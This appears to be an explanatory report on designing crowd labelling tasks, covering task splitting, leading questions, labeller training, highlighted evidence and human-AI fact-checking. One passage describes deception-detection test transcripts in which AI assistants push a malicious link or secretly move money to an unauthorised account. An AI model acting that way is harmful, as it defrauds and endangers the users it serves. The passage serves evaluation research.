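| Task | Test items | People alone | With subtasks | With two suggestions | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Questions about long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Very hard exam questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
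| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Spotting deception (three sets) | 17 | 9 | 0 | 13 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 47 | 46 |

Xu and colleagues report gains from subtasks of 10 percentage points on search (two questions), 25 on long reading (four questions) and 18 on the exam questions (two questions). But overall, participants did worse with subtasks (29.5%) than without (35.2%).

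The gain on search questions is small, but it is the most believable of the three. Each question combines several facts, as in "Who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born?" Each fact can be looked up separately, and the model sent nearly half of the subtasks to people, who could search the web. The two successes on the exam questions concerned a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the permeability of textiles. In both, the subtasks gave people something definite to look up.

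On long reading, only 0.5% of the subtasks went to people. Xu and colleagues think the subtasks helped by directing attention to the relevant passages, but the model got exactly the same score alone. The simplest explanation for the gain is that the model read better than the people it replaced.

Splitting the task hurt deception detection. Unaided participants got 9 of 17 right, while the subtask version got none. Each item was a transcript of a conversation or a task, and the question was whether the AI assistant in it behaved suspiciously. In one, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link while chatting about gardening, and GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. In another, an assistant secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The 14 subtasks dealt with spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and the model answered all of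 them confidently by itself. Neither list included a question about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Still, zero is a strange score for a yes-or-no question. About a third of the transcripts in these collections were harmless, so a system that labelled every transcript harmless would normally get some right. Perhaps the final step often produced no usable "yes" or "no". Xu and colleagues attribute the score to the missing question and don't discuss this possibility.

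The science questions required satisfying several constraints at once, for example to work out a molecule's structure, and most participants lacked the knowledge to help. On some questions the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence and still got the final answer wrong. The drop from six correct answers to one may be exaggerated, because the correct option always came first on the list and unaided participants picked the first option in 38% of their answers to science questions, compared with 21% on the other multiple-choice sets.

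### Showing two candidate answers

The second arm, in which participants saw two suggestions, did better. Individual participants answered 38.3% of the questions correctly, up from 28.4% without help and just above the model's 37.7%. After a majority vote, the gain shrank to about three points (35.2% to 38.5%), or four of the 122 questions.

Most of the improvement came from people accepting good suggestions. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the 46 questions that the model got right, and by 5.3 points on the 76 it got wrong. The smaller gain could be due to chance, but the uncertainty ranges of the two gains overlap, so the experiment gives only moderate evidence that suggestions help more when the model is right. Participants adopted the model's suggestion in 61% of their answers to the 76 questions it got wrong. Accepting a machine's wrong suggestion is called *over-reliance*,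 and it is a serious drawback if people are asked in order to catch the machine's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues conclude that subtasks carry less risk of over-reliance, because people answer them without seeing the model's answers. But they also describe the subtask screen as showing the model's proposed answers, so it isn't clear what participants saw.

The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from results for single sets of questions. They tested only laypeople, one model, one way of splitting and one way of showing suggestions, and some of the public questions may have been in the model's training data. When a rule based on confidence chose between the human and model answers across all 952 test questions, neither kind of help raised accuracy by more than 0.4 points over the model alone. The researchers estimate that the study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect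 that small.

### Which tasks can be split

People must be able to answer each sub-question separately. Anyone can look up the year of Pelosi's birth without knowing who won the election. But the parts of a molecule's structure constrain each other, so a person working on one part can't tell whether it is right until she sees the rest.

Each piece also has to contain the context it needs. The request for a dance did not, and neither did the app review that mentioned "the same problem" but was missing its first half.

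Finally, someone with the correct answer to every sub-question must be able to work out the correct verdict from those answers. A requester can check this quickly by answering the sub-questions correctly for a few items herself and seeing whether the combined answers give the right verdict. Perfect answers to the ten gardening questions would not reveal the malicious link, so hiring better labellers would have wasted money.

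Finding the claims in a debate speech is hard to split into small questions. Lavee, Kotlerman and colleagues (2019), in *Crowd-sourcing annotation of complex NLU tasks*, needed such labels for Project Debater, an IBM system that debates people. Labellers received a speech several minutes long and a list of claims, and marked the claims the speaker made or implied. The obvious way to split this task is to show labellers one sentence and one claim at a time and ask whether the sentence makes the claim. A fixed rule then counts the claim as present if any sentence got a "yes".

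The first obstacle is the number of questions. An average speech had 28.7 sentences and 65.6 possible claims, or about 1,880 sentence-claim pairs, which comes to over two million pairs for the 1,127 speeches. The rule also makes false alarms more likely. If labellers wrongly said "yes" to 5% of pairs, independently, a claim that appears nowhere in a 29-sentence speech would have a 77% chance of getting at least one "yes".

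Some claims are spread across several sentences. One speaker said that democracy is about protecting rights, that people have a right not to vote, and that nobody should face a penalty for staying at home. The speaker clearly argued that compulsory voting is undemocratic, but a labeller who saw only one of these sentences could reasonably say "no".

Lavee and colleagues tried the split on a sample, using only sentences whose wording resembled the claim, and compared the results with labels from people who had the whole speech.

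| Label from single sentences | Whole speech: explicit | Whole speech: implied | Whole speech: not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim present | 150 | 137 | 102 |
| Claim absent | 301 | 436 | 1,889 |

Of the 1,024 claims that labellers found in the whole speeches, the split version found 287, or 28%. (The paper gives the share of claims present as 20% for whole speeches and 7.5% for single sentences, but it divides by the number of sentence pairs. The figures in the table work out to 34% and 13%.) Missing context can't explain all of the misses, because the split version also missed two thirds of the explicit claims. In many of those cases, the program had probably not selected the right sentence. The 102 claims in the top right of the table are better evidence about context. When the researchers checked them, the single-sentence label was wrong in 78% of cases, often because the labeller had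 misread the sentence without its surroundings.

So Lavee and colleagues stopped splitting the task and showed labellers the full speech, as text and audio, with up to 20 claims at a time. An open crowd did this badly, with an average kappa of 0.24 between labellers, compared with 0.40 for experts. A group of 28 crowd workers, chosen for their earlier work on the task, reached 0.45 and labelled 73,931 speech-claim pairs, eight times as many as the experts had.

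They also suggest still getting sentence labels by labelling the whole speech first, then searching it only for the claims that labellers found. If a quarter of the claims are present, as in the data from the selected group, this takes about 470 questions per speech instead of 1,880.

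## Using questions in place of training, and when a question leads the answer

The 28 people who found claims in debate speeches had practised on the task before, but most projects start with labellers who are new to it. The requester can train them or word the questions so that anyone who reads the language well can answer. Careful wording costs less than training and is sometimes all a project needs, but the way a question presents the choice also affects people's answers.

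### Asking who did what

Semantic role labelling means marking, for each verb in a sentence, who did what to whom, when and where. Experts commonly use PropBank, a scheme with numbered roles whose meanings change with the verb. "Arg2" is the recipient for "give" but the seller for "buy", so an annotator has to study the guidelines and look up each verb.

In 2015 Luheng He and colleagues proposed question-answer driven semantic role labelling (QA-SRL), which replaces the role names with ordinary questions. For a given verb, the labeller writes questions about it that the sentence answers, and copies each answer from the sentence. Here is "The nurse gave the patient an injection on Monday" labelled both ways.

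| Words in the sentence | Expert label | Question that they answer |
|---|---|---|
| the nurse | Arg0 | Who gave something? |
| an injection | Arg1 | What did someone give? |
| the patient | Arg2 | Who did someone give something to? |
| on Monday | ArgM-TMP | When did someone give something? |

The labeller never has to learn what a role is. If the sentence begins "The patient was given an injection", the nurse is still the answer to "Who gave something?", whereas a rule of thumb such as "the subject is the giver" would mislead the labeller.

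Plain questions made it affordable to label a lot of text. In *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing* (2018), FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues collected over 250,000 question-answer pairs for more than 64,000 sentences. They then trained software to produce such pairs, and human judges found 82.6% of its questions and 77.6% of its answers correct.

A similar approach works for grammar. In *Linguistic Wisdom from the Crowd*, Chang, Lee-Goldman and Tseng (2016) wanted labellers at Google to mark noun phrases. They asked people to mark the thing a phrase refers to and then the words that describe it, without explaining syntax. In a phrase about several close encounters with foxes and deer, the thing referred to is "encounters". People disagreed about where some of the pieces began and ended, so a program later joined the pieces into a standard noun phrase.

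### Two formats, two sets of labels

Requesters can usually turn a technical label into plain language in more than one way, and the choice affects the labels. This is true of discourse relations, the links between neighbouring sentences, such as cause, contrast or example. They are hard to label when no word like "because" marks them. Suppose one sentence reports the assassination of Caesar and the next reports a new series of civil wars. A labeller can type a connecting word that fits between the two, such as "consequently" if the second event resulted from the first, or "in addition" if the writer is only adding a fact. If the word is ambiguous, she then picks a clearer one from a short list. Or she can turn one sentence into a question that the other answers, such as "What is the result of Caesar being assassinated?"

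In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023) collected ten answers in each format for 1,200 pairs of sentences. When only labels with at least two votes were counted, the formats shared at least one label for 88% of the pairs but produced exactly the same set of labels for only 6%.

Some of the differences have traceable causes. On about 600 pairs that experts had also labelled, the connecting-word method produced 187 "result" labels that the experts had not given, and the question method produced 110. Workers sometimes typed "as a result" for a link inside the first sentence instead of the link between the two. The question format led to errors about the order of events. In a passage where Mr Dursley leaves the house and then drives off, most workers built the question "After what he left the house?" They probably meant "What did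 he do after he left the house?", but the recorded label reversed the order. Pyatkin and colleagues recommend replacing the opening "After what" with "What happens after".

The question format did better with rare relations. English has no common connecting word to show that the previous sentence was an example of the current one, but the question "What is an example of...?" works whichever sentence comes first.

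Labelling 20 pairs also took longer with questions (20 minutes) than with connecting words (7 minutes). At the rates the researchers paid, ten answers per pair cost £1.25 with questions and 94p with connecting words. They suggest using connecting words for every pair, then asking questions only about the pairs labelled "result". In a simulation on the Wikipedia texts, this raised the share of pairs with at least one label matching the experts' from 85% to 91%.

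Models learn patterns specific to the format used to collect their labels. Classifiers trained on connecting-word labels matched new connecting-word labels better than question labels for the same texts (for example, 52% against 34% on speeches from the European Parliament). Combining the votes from both formats for the 1,200 pairs raised the best accuracy on expert-labelled newspaper text from 34% to 41%, but lowered it on Wikipedia from 70% to 67%. Different people worked in each format, 199 with connecting words and 43 with questions, so part of the difference between the labels may come from the workers.

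Workers choose different labels when they type a connecting word than when they pick one from a list. Yung and Demberg (2024), in *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, had nearly 6,500 pairs that workers had labelled by typing labelled again from a list of 28 connecting words. Workers chose "result" and "conjunction" (the label for merely adding something) about twice as often when typing. With the list, ten workers gave each pair 6.3 different labels on average, compared with 4.3 with typing, and the most popular label got 40% of the votes, compared with 51%. The same shift appeared in 3,223 cases where one person had labelled the same pair both ways, so a change of workers can't explain it.

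Workers agreed more when they typed their answers than when they chose from a list, but some of that agreement came from people using the same everyday words. In one passage from a novel, a man hears a groan and then, by the light of a match, sees a shape on the floor. The typed answers gave "conjunction", while the list gave "precedence", meaning that one event follows the other. Workers who used lists for the German, French and Czech versions also chose "precedence". Not all of the extra variety in the list answers is insight, though, because Yung and Demberg did not remove careless workers during the second round, whereas the first project did.

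### Guiding and leading questions

A *guiding question*, such as "Who gave something?", helps the labeller work through a criterion without suggesting the answer. A *leading question* makes one answer more likely through its wording or framing. A question can both guide and lead. For example, "What is the result of Caesar being assassinated?" helps a labeller think about causes, but presupposes that the text describes a result.

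Here are two ways to ask about a message in the threat filter.

| | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What is the writer of this message doing? | Threatening to hurt someone; being rude or angry without a threat; neither; can't tell |
| Leading | A user reported this message as a threat. Do you agree that the writer threatens to hurt someone? | Yes; no |

The second version mentions another person's verdict and asks the labeller to agree with it. The earlier wording, "Does the writer threaten to hurt someone?", falls between the two versions. It puts no pressure on the labeller, but it gives only one reading of the message, so she has to think of the others herself.

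Survey researchers have studied these effects for decades. *Acquiescence* is a tendency to say "yes" or to agree, whatever the question. *Satisficing* means settling for the first answer that seems good enough. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) list both among the problems to look for in labelling in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers. They suspect that repetitive work makes labellers more prone to such problems than survey respondents are.

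When labellers are asked about something rare, even a slight tendency to agree can make most of the "yes" labels wrong. Suppose 50 messages out of 1,000 are threats, and labellers recognise all of them but also say "yes" to 10% of the harmless ones. The dataset then has 145 "threats", of which 95 are harmless. If the mistaken answers fall at random, a majority vote of three cuts the 95 to about 27. But people probably agree most readily when a message looks a bit like a threat, for example because it is rude. If so, the errors are systematic, voting removes fewer of them, and the model learns to label rude messages as threats.

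A requester can detect acquiescence by asking half the labellers the opposite question, "Is this message harmless?" In the example, 14.5% of the answers to the first question would be "yes". If the labellers also said "yes" to 10% of the threats when asked whether they were harmless, 95.5% of the answers to the second question would be "yes". These figures add up to 110%, although no message can be both a threat and harmless.

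With satisficing, the direction of the error depends on which answer takes the least effort. *Visual Semantic Role Labeling* (2015) had labellers answer questions such as whether the person in a blue box was holding something. They answered 450 questions in about 15 minutes, or about two seconds each. The answer for every picture was set to "no" unless the labeller pressed a key to change it, so someone who stopped paying attention would produce a long run of "no" answers. Fifty of the questions were tests with known answers, which can expose this if the correct answer to enough of them is "yes".

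### Two criteria in one question

Survey designers also try to avoid double-barrelled questions, which ask two things at once ("Is the service fast and friendly?"), because nobody can tell which part a "no" refers to. That ambiguity matters less to a requester who wants only the items that meet both criteria, though the compound question might still be harder to answer well.

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020) tested this on long documents in *On the impact of predicate complexity in crowdsourced classification tasks*, with 1,185 workers from the platform Toloka. Some workers answered one compound question, such as whether a paper describes a study that uses an exercise game and virtual reality. Others answered two simple questions on one screen. In a third arrangement, different people answered each simple question. The table shows F1 scores for the final verdict on both criteria, after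 a majority vote of three.

| Documents | Share meeting both criteria | Compound question | Two questions, one screen | Two questions, different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on exercise games | 40% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Papers on exercise games | 20% | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Papers on inequality in old age | 40% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Papers on inequality in old age | 20% | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
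| Product reviews | 40% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Wikipedia comments | 40% | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Checks of other workers' answers | 40% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Asking two questions on one screen did better than asking the compound question in five of the seven rows, and asking different people each question did better in four. Each row covers only about 100 documents, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Ramírez and colleagues also report improvements of up to 97%, but they compare the compound verdict with the answers to one of the simple questions, and answering one simple question is an easier task.

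Splitting a question doesn't always help, because misses add up over two questions as they do over several stages. If labellers answer each simple question correctly 90% of the time, independently, the requester keeps only 81% of the documents that meet both criteria, but lets through only 1% of those that meet neither and 9% of those that meet just one. A compound question answered with 90% accuracy would keep 90% of the wanted documents and let through 10% of the rest. Splitting therefore improves precision, but it improves recall only if people's accuracy on the compound question is below 81%. Simulations by Ramírez and colleagues show a similar trade-off, with the compound question doing best when there are few criteria and the requester mainly wants to avoid missing anything.

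The median worker took 23 to 34 seconds to answer the compound question and 37 to 54 seconds to answer two questions on one screen. The reported times for separate workers, 37 to 45 seconds, understate the total labour because the researchers counted only the slower of the two answers for each document. In a pilot with short documents, splitting the question brought no improvement, so a requester with short texts has little reason to pay for it.

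### What ImageNet's workers saw

The best-known example of a question that leads the answer comes from ImageNet, where workers checked the results of web searches. A version with 1,000 categories and more than a million pictures became the basis of a yearly competition. The effects of the labelling question spread widely because more than fifty institutions took part (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

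For each category, workers saw a description, links to Wikipedia and a grid of pictures. They had to select every picture that contained such an object, whatever else was in it. They did not know what the other 999 categories were. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, call this "a somewhat leading question". A worker who sees a small dog under the name of one breed of terrier has little reason to reject it, unless she knows that the dataset includes 23 other breeds of terrier. Laziness is a less likely explanation for wrong selections, since a worker who did nothing would have selected no pictures.

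Tsipras and colleagues took ten pictures from each category, 10,000 in all. For each picture, they combined the official label with the top five guesses of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels. New workers then answered the original kind of question for every label. For nearly 40% of the pictures, the workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. Even when a picture showed a single object, they often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten.

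In a second step, other workers saw a shortlist of the most popular labels, usually fewer than five. They chose one label for each object and said which object was the main one. These workers settled on far fewer labels, partly because the instructions allowed only one label per object and the shortlist had already removed the weaker candidates. Choosing from a list also doesn't guarantee the right answer. The workers' main label matched the official one on only about 80% of the pictures, and either label can be wrong.

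The second step also showed that 2,156 of the pictures contained objects from at least two categories. For 650 of these, most workers named a main object that differed from the official label. For example, many pictures in the category "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, show a soldier wearing one, and people tended to label them "military uniform".

Tsipras and colleagues then measured how existing models did on these pictures. All of them scored about ten points lower on pictures with several objects when only the official label counted as correct. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers accepted the label of any object in the picture, so much of the apparent weakness came from the scoring. When people disagreed with the official label about the main object, models still gave the official label far more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For some pairs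 of similar categories, no model could tell the two apart much better than chance.

The explanations for these results are inferences. Tsipras and colleagues think models pick up on patterns peculiar to ImageNet, for instance that pictures labelled "pickelhaube" often show a uniform but those labelled "military uniform" seldom show a pickelhaube. This is plausible, but they did not test which parts of a picture the models relied on. They also suggest that the web searches mixed up similar categories and that workers failed to sort them out. The wording was also at fault in places, since the descriptions of "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" linked to overlapping Wikipedia pages. No one trained a model on labels collected with a different question, so the study can't show how much of the models' behaviour is due to the leading question rather than the search engines.

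Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, provide more direct evidence that the labelling procedure mattered. They relabelled ImageNet's validation pictures more carefully and rescored models of the time. Recent models' gains over earlier ones were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old. Some of the reported progress therefore came from getting better at predicting the original labels, including their quirks.

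### Where questions are not enough

FitzGerald and colleagues reported that their questions about verbs captured most of what they were meant to capture. In *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation*, Roit, Klein and colleagues (2019) tried the method on new texts, but workers left out too much for the labels to be useful. The researchers went back to selecting and training workers, and added a step to consolidate the answers. *Crowdsourcing Question-Answer Meaning Representations* (2017) describes a similar problem with a related scheme, where the answers from one labeller per word missed many of the relations that experts mark.

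This is probably because labellers in these projects write the questions as well as the answers. Plain language lets them do this without learning the theory, but they still have to learn how thorough to be. A labeller can easily say when the nurse gave the injection, but she will leave out "on Monday" if she doesn't think to ask.

A question alone is also not enough when the requester needs answers in a fixed form. Chang and colleagues asked people to explain pairs of nouns in their own words. For example, a kitchen table is a table in a kitchen, while a dinner table is a table for eating dinner. This worked until the person building the model wanted the explanations to follow a small set of patterns, some of them unnatural. The team then had to write longer guidelines and show labellers example answers as feedback. In their experience, people learned more from examples than from definitions.

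Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, put training to a randomised test. Their workers wrote multiple-choice questions about short texts instead of labelling items, and the aim was to get questions that people find easy and models find hard. The researchers assigned workers at random to four groups:

- The first group got instructions and examples only.
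- The second also had to explain each question they wrote.
- The third went through a tutorial and three practice rounds. Experts graded the first round, and the best workers graded the other two.
- The fourth had the same training, with experts grading every round.

Workers in the two trained groups got feedback after each round, and those with the lowest grades had to leave. The table shows how far two language models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, scored below people on questions where every checker agreed on the answer.

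| Group | RoBERTa's gap | UnifiedQA's gap | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 7.0 points | 2.9 points | $1.75 |
| Written explanations | 5.5 points | 2.9 points | $2.00 |
| Mostly crowd feedback | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | $5.00 |
| Expert feedback | 13.9 points | 6.7 points | $4.23 |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap for both models. Crowd feedback cost more and had no consistent effect, probably because the crowd graders often disagreed with one another (their alpha was 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the experts). The questions in the crowd-feedback group also became harder mainly after the first round, which experts had graded. Asking for explanations didn't help. About half of the explanations the researchers checked were copies or near-copies of others, nearly all of them trivial.

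It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from learning. Only a fifth of the workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round, so the expert group had lost most of its weaker writers by then, whether or not the feedback taught the others anything. When Nangia and colleagues trained models on the harder questions, the models were not noticeably better, although 1,500 questions may be too few to tell.

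Most of the cost of such training comes at the start. The final round cost $1.75 per question with or without training, so expert training added about $3,900 to a set of 1,580 questions. Training would add 39 cents per question if the same writers went on to produce 10,000, and nearly $8 per question for a set of 500.

Software can give some of the feedback more cheaply. One method is *gated instruction*, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2016 for labelling relations between people, places and organisations in text. Workers practise on examples with known answers, the program corrects each mistake at once, and workers can't start on the real items until they have passed. This requires clear right answers, so it suits labelling better than question writing.

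OpenAI trained its labellers much more thoroughly for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web. The contractors, most of whom had a degree, compared pairs of answers. They had a 17-page manual and first had to pass a trial that staff checked by hand. A comparison took ten minutes on average, even though the labellers could see the sources the model cited. One of the developers later estimated that collecting comparisons this carefully, instead of taking quick clicks from a crowd, accounted for about a third of the work on the project.

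Two hours of training take as long as 12 of these comparisons, a small share of the work for a contractor who makes hundreds of them. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question about a picture every two seconds could give 3,600 answers in that time. A requester with short questions should therefore try better wording first, for example by showing ImageNet's workers the categories that people tend to confuse. But no wording will help a layperson tell 24 breeds of terrier apart, so for those pictures the requester has to teach people the differences or hire someone who already knows them.

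## Showing labellers highlighted evidence

A labeller can understand a question and still miss the sentence that answers it. In a website's privacy policy, for example, a promise not to share customers' data may appear pages away from a list of companies that receive it. For long items like this, requesters can add *highlighted evidence*, which consists of passages marked or quoted because they are relevant to the question.

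If the requester or a program highlights relevant passages in advance, labellers can save time by skimming the rest, and they may notice a sentence they would otherwise have missed. But highlights draw attention away from the unmarked text, so a labeller who sees a highlighted promise may never read the exceptions to it.

Another practice is to ask labellers to mark or copy the passage that supports their answer. This is more work for them, but whoever checks the label may not have to reread the whole item. It could also raise accuracy, since people can't easily quote a text they haven't read. It steers labellers less than ready-made highlights do, but it may favour the answer that is easiest to support with a quotation.

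A program can also show the labeller its reasoning or its verdict, such as "This policy allows sharing". Checking a verdict may take less time than reaching one, and labellers will make fewer mistakes if the program is usually right and they can tell when it is wrong. If they can't tell, they will repeat its mistakes, because a displayed verdict suggests an answer, much as a leading question does.

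### How good the highlights have to be

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, whose group later studied compound questions, tested the effect of highlights in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019). Workers on Figure Eight answered one yes-or-no question per document: whether a research abstract described a study of people aged 60 or over, whether an abstract described technology for socialising online, or whether a product review was about a book. Earlier workers had highlighted the passages they based their own answers on. Two researchers graded these 2,722 highlights as good, suboptimal, neutral or, if they could lead a reader to the wrong answer, bad.

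This let the researchers control the quality of the highlights people saw. They assigned 1,337 workers at random to six groups. One group saw plain text, and four saw highlights that were useful (good or suboptimal) on 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% of the documents respectively. The last group saw all the highlights for a document merged, with stronger colour on the words that more people had marked. The table gives medians.

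| Question | Accuracy, plain text | Accuracy, all highlights useful | Time, plain text | Time, fastest group with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 67% | 78% | 12.8 s | 12.4 s (merged) |
| Socialising online | 67% | 67% | 32.5 s | 18.5 s (none useful) |
| Book review | 94% | 94% | 15.6 s | 9.5 s (all useful) |

Useful highlights did not reliably make workers more accurate. The rise from 67% to 78% is the difference between six and seven right answers out of nine, and could easily be due to chance. But poor highlights made workers less accurate. On the book reviews, workers whose highlights were useful only a third of the time did significantly worse than every other group, including the one with plain text. On the question about socialising online, the group with only useless highlights did worse than the group with only useful ones.

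Useful highlights saved time on two of the three questions. But on the question about socialising online, the fastest group was the one that saw only unhelpful highlights. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers learned to ignore the colour and look elsewhere. That doesn't explain why they were faster than the plain-text group, since someone who ignores highlights should need about as long as someone who has none. Perhaps seeing marked text made people feel they could answer after less reading. If so, part of the time saved in the other groups may also come from reading less rather than finding the answer sooner.

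A second experiment used only long abstracts, with useful highlights on 83% of them. When workers saw six abstracts per page, highlights cut the median time per answer by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds. Median accuracy stayed at 67%. However, only 23% of workers offered the plain version accepted it, compared with 41% for the highlighted version. The plain version may have kept only the more committed workers, who probably read more slowly and carefully. This difference could have exaggerated the time saving and hidden a gain in accuracy. The higher uptake is also useful to a requester who needs many labellers.

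In a third experiment, three programs of the time chose the highlights, and only between 18% and 62% of their choices were useful. On all three questions, the pooled answers had a lower F1 score with any of these programs' highlights than with plain text. Two were general summarisers that did not take the question into account. The third did, but it looked for signs of online socialising even in papers unrelated to the subject. Current language models would probably choose better passages. But a requester who asks a model for "the passage that shows this paper is about socialising online" still assumes that the paper contains one.

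### Privacy policies

In *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies* (2016), Wilson, Schaub and colleagues tried machine-chosen highlights on much longer texts. They asked nine multiple-choice questions about each policy, such as whether the site shares financial information with other companies. They decided against splitting each policy among workers, because a rule and its exceptions may be in different sections. Ten Mechanical Turk workers read each of 26 policies in full, taking an average of 24 minutes and earning $6 per policy.

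Five graduate students with a background in law and public policy supplied the answer key. On 140 questions, at least four of the five students agreed on an answer and at least 80% of the workers agreed on one. The two answers matched on 135 of these questions. On another 54 questions, at least four students agreed but the workers did not reach 80% agreement, so the high accuracy applies only to the clearer parts of the policies.

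For 12 of the policies, other workers saw highlights on the five or ten paragraphs that a program had ranked as most relevant to each question. They finished sooner than workers with no highlights, and accuracy was 97–98% in every group. The paper's introduction says that highlights increase accuracy, but the researchers found mistakes in their analysis. *Corrigendum for "Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies"* (2016) claims only that highlights can save time without affecting accuracy, and withdraws a finding that they made the task feel easier. Accuracy this high left hardly any room for improvement. The figure also leaves out questions on which the workers disagreed, so it would not reveal a highlight that misled half of them.

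### Asking labellers to show their evidence

Wilson and colleagues also required workers to select the passages that supported most of their answers, and received very few bogus submissions. They attribute this to good pay and to admitting only workers with a strong record. They did not test the task without the passage requirement.

*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) compared labels collected with and without supporting evidence. Mechanical Turk workers judged how relevant 700 web pages were to various searches. In one version of the task, they only gave a rating on a four-point scale. In another, they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support the rating. Each page received five ratings in each version. The researchers reduced these ratings and existing expert labels to "relevant" or "not relevant", then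 compared them.

Single workers were right 65% of the time when they weren't asked for excerpts and 80% when they were. Asking for excerpts also raised the accuracy of a majority vote among five workers from 84% of pages to 92%. These gains came just from asking, since the researchers ignored the excerpts when calculating the figures. Kutlu and colleagues argue that finding a believable excerpt for a random answer takes at least as much effort as finding an honest one, and that workers may expect someone to check.

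The extra work added little time for experienced workers. Those who had judged at least 20 pages took an average of 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. They did about half of the work but made up only 8% of the workers, and even they had been slower with excerpts at first. In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues, marking all the telling words and phrases in film reviews doubled the time per review.

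Both versions paid five cents per page, so people who wanted quick money may have avoided the version with excerpts, leaving a more careful group behind. This makes the gain in accuracy harder to interpret. The shares of experienced and inexperienced workers were similar in the two versions, and both groups did better with excerpts, so experience doesn't explain the gain, but differences in diligence still could. A requester benefits either way, but if the effect comes from putting off careless people, it will be weaker among labellers who have already been screened.

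Excerpts also make a label easier to check. In a third version, reviewers saw the page, the first worker's rating and the excerpt, and had to say why they agreed or disagreed. One worker had rated a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, then pasted in a passage offering rescue dogs to new owners. The reviewer changed the rating to "Definitely Relevant". The first workers were wrong on 22% of pages. Reviewers corrected 82% of those mistakes and introduced no new ones, so seeing someone else's rating doesn't always mislead people. The reviewers may have done well partly because they had to write a reason, and partly because some of the mistakes were as obvious as the one about rescue dogs.

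An excerpt can't prove that something is absent. A sentence about pigs does not show that there is nothing about dogs on the rest of the page. Kutlu and colleagues still required an excerpt for "not relevant", because otherwise that answer would have been less work and might have attracted workers in a hurry. In the privacy-policy task, workers did not have to select a passage if they answered "not applicable", so that was the quickest answer.

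### Quotations with and without an argument

Labellers can also be shown quotations alongside an argument for one of the answers. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this as a step towards training models to explain their answers. It used stories of about 5,000 words and questions with two possible answers. For each answer, right or wrong, a freelance writer made a short argument and picked one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a reader chose the answer they had argued for.

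The 194 readers had 90 seconds per question, too little time to read the story. On the half of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, their accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% when quotations for both answers were added, and 71.7% when both quotations and arguments were added. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

Readers also finished sooner with quotations, taking a median of 54 seconds compared with 69 for the story alone. But each extra quotation for an answer raised the share of readers who chose it by 2.8 percentage points, or 4.2 when there were arguments as well. A requester who shows three passages for "yes" and one for "no" therefore nudges labellers towards "yes", even if every passage is accurate.

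Nearly a quarter of the 91 readers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments and had stopped using them. This was sensible, since half the arguments defended a wrong answer, but those readers were no more accurate than the ones who kept reading the arguments. Parrish and colleagues caution that the two arguments did not respond to each other, and that a real exchange might help more.

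### Help from a program that is usually more accurate

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder problem of how people can improve on a program that beats them on average. The Google DeepMind researchers collected judgements of whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini were factually accurate. Three trained fact-checkers per sentence provided the answer key. Ordinary participants from Prolific, working alone with a web search, were right 75.1% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences (an appendix gives 84.7%).

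The program was right on 87.7%. It was a version of Gemini trained to work in steps:

1. It divides the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence about each claim.
3. It picks out word-for-word quotations from the results.
4. It explains, claim by claim, what the quotations imply.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the sentence.

The researchers ran the program 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They measured the program's confidence as the share of remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs gave "accurate", confidence was 61%.

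The program's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of these, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Using human labels for these sentences and the program's verdicts for the other 1,638 brought accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. That figure is probably a little high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result.

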